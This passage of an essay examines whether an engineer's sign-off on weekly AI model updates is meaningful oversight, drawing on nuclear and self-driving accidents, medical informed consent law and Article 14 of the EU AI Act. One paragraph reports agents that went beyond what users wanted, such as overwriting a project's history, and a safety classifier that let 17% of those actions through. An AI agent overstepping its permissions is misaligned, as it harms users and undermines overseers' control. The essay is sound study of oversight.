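Her main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and operators relied instead on a misleading reading. Thinking too much water was flowing, they shut off the remaining pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But the managers had ignored a filter problem for weeks, and the plant's designers had built a control room that did not show operators what they needed to know.

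Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

The engineer could easily end up in the same position. The company chose the tests and built the review page, but the log contains only her name.

A named approver can be useful even if she can't judge the weights. Because she has to sign, she has a reason to ask for evidence, and people who want her signature have a reason to produce it. Requiring her approval also means that deployment stops unless somebody approves it, which is safer than a process that continues unless somebody objects. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra showed that a company can use such a requirement to refuse a model that nobody can read.

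Green's proposal supports this reply. He uses "human oversight" to mean human judgement about a single decision, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score. In its place, he wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human overseers can do their job, and to get public review and approval before adopting it. This process is much closer to a deployment decision than to a permission request. His criticism therefore applies to the engineer's approval only if the company has no evidence that her review works.

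The reply also depends on her being free to refuse. If she has to approve every Monday and a refusal would damage her career, her signature gives nobody a reason to produce better evidence. The company's records can show whether she has ever asked for more tests or delayed an update, and what happened when she did. Dividing responsibility according to control would also be fairer. She could answer for whether the file was the right one and passed the agreed tests, while the managers who chose those tests and gave her two minutes could answer for what the tests missed.

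### What patients have to understand

Medicine has the most developed account of how a person can authorize something she doesn't fully understand. A patient may consent to an operation without knowing how the anaesthetic works. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), distinguish consent that satisfies an institution's rules from consent in which a person really authorizes something, with substantial understanding and free from others' control. A patient who signs a consent form may have given only the first kind.

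Under English law, a patient's consent is valid only if she understands in broad terms what the doctor will do. Otherwise, the operation is battery. The doctor must also disclose material risks and reasonable alternatives. If he leaves one out, her consent is usually still valid, but he may be liable for negligence.

The UK Supreme Court set out the test for a material risk in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and her doctor did not tell her about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. His shoulders got stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would.

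On this model, the engineer gives real permission if she knows the file will replace the model customers talk to. If the pipeline's operators hide a failed test from her, her permission may still be valid, but they are at fault. The Bybit signers, by contrast, did not really consent, because the thieves had deceived them about the basic nature of the transaction.

Permission also has limits, which an automated approver can misjudge. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier allowed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

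The comparison with medicine has limits too. A patient mainly risks her own body, so she may accept a foolish risk or ask not to hear the details. The engineer puts customers at risk, and she has no right to decline information on their behalf. She therefore needs better evidence than a patient does, but she will often have worse. A surgeon can describe the risks of an operation because thousands of people have had it, whereas nobody has used this week's update. The update's author may know no more about it than the engineer does, and may be the party she is supposed to check.

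The surgeon and the hospital also remain responsible for doing the operation properly after the patient consents. The company's log, by contrast, makes the engineer answerable for an update that other people and systems produced.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written a standard of understanding into law, for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

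- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

As with a patient, this standard is about what the system can do and where it fails, so the overseer doesn't have to know how the weights produce an answer. For remote biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

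The requirement to stay aware of automation bias looks weak given Green's evidence that people who know about the bias still show it. The law also requires oversight to be "effective", and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses the problem of defining clear standards for that.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed it that summer along with most other duties for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates must comply from 2 August 2028. A model that answers questions about refunds would probably not count as high-risk, although one that ranked job applicants would.

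Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 covers oversight "during the period in which they are in use", not the approval of model updates. Other parts of the Act deal with changes. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a high-risk system counts as new if a change may affect whether it complies with the Act. It then needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements. An update that made a system harder to oversee could therefore trigger a new assessment, but Article 14 would not require the person who approved the update to understand it.

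The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after their release. Changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not require a new assessment, according to the copy of the law in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*. This resembles the FDA's plans for medical devices. It is less clear whether a model counts as continuing to learn if engineers retrain it separately and install a new version every week.
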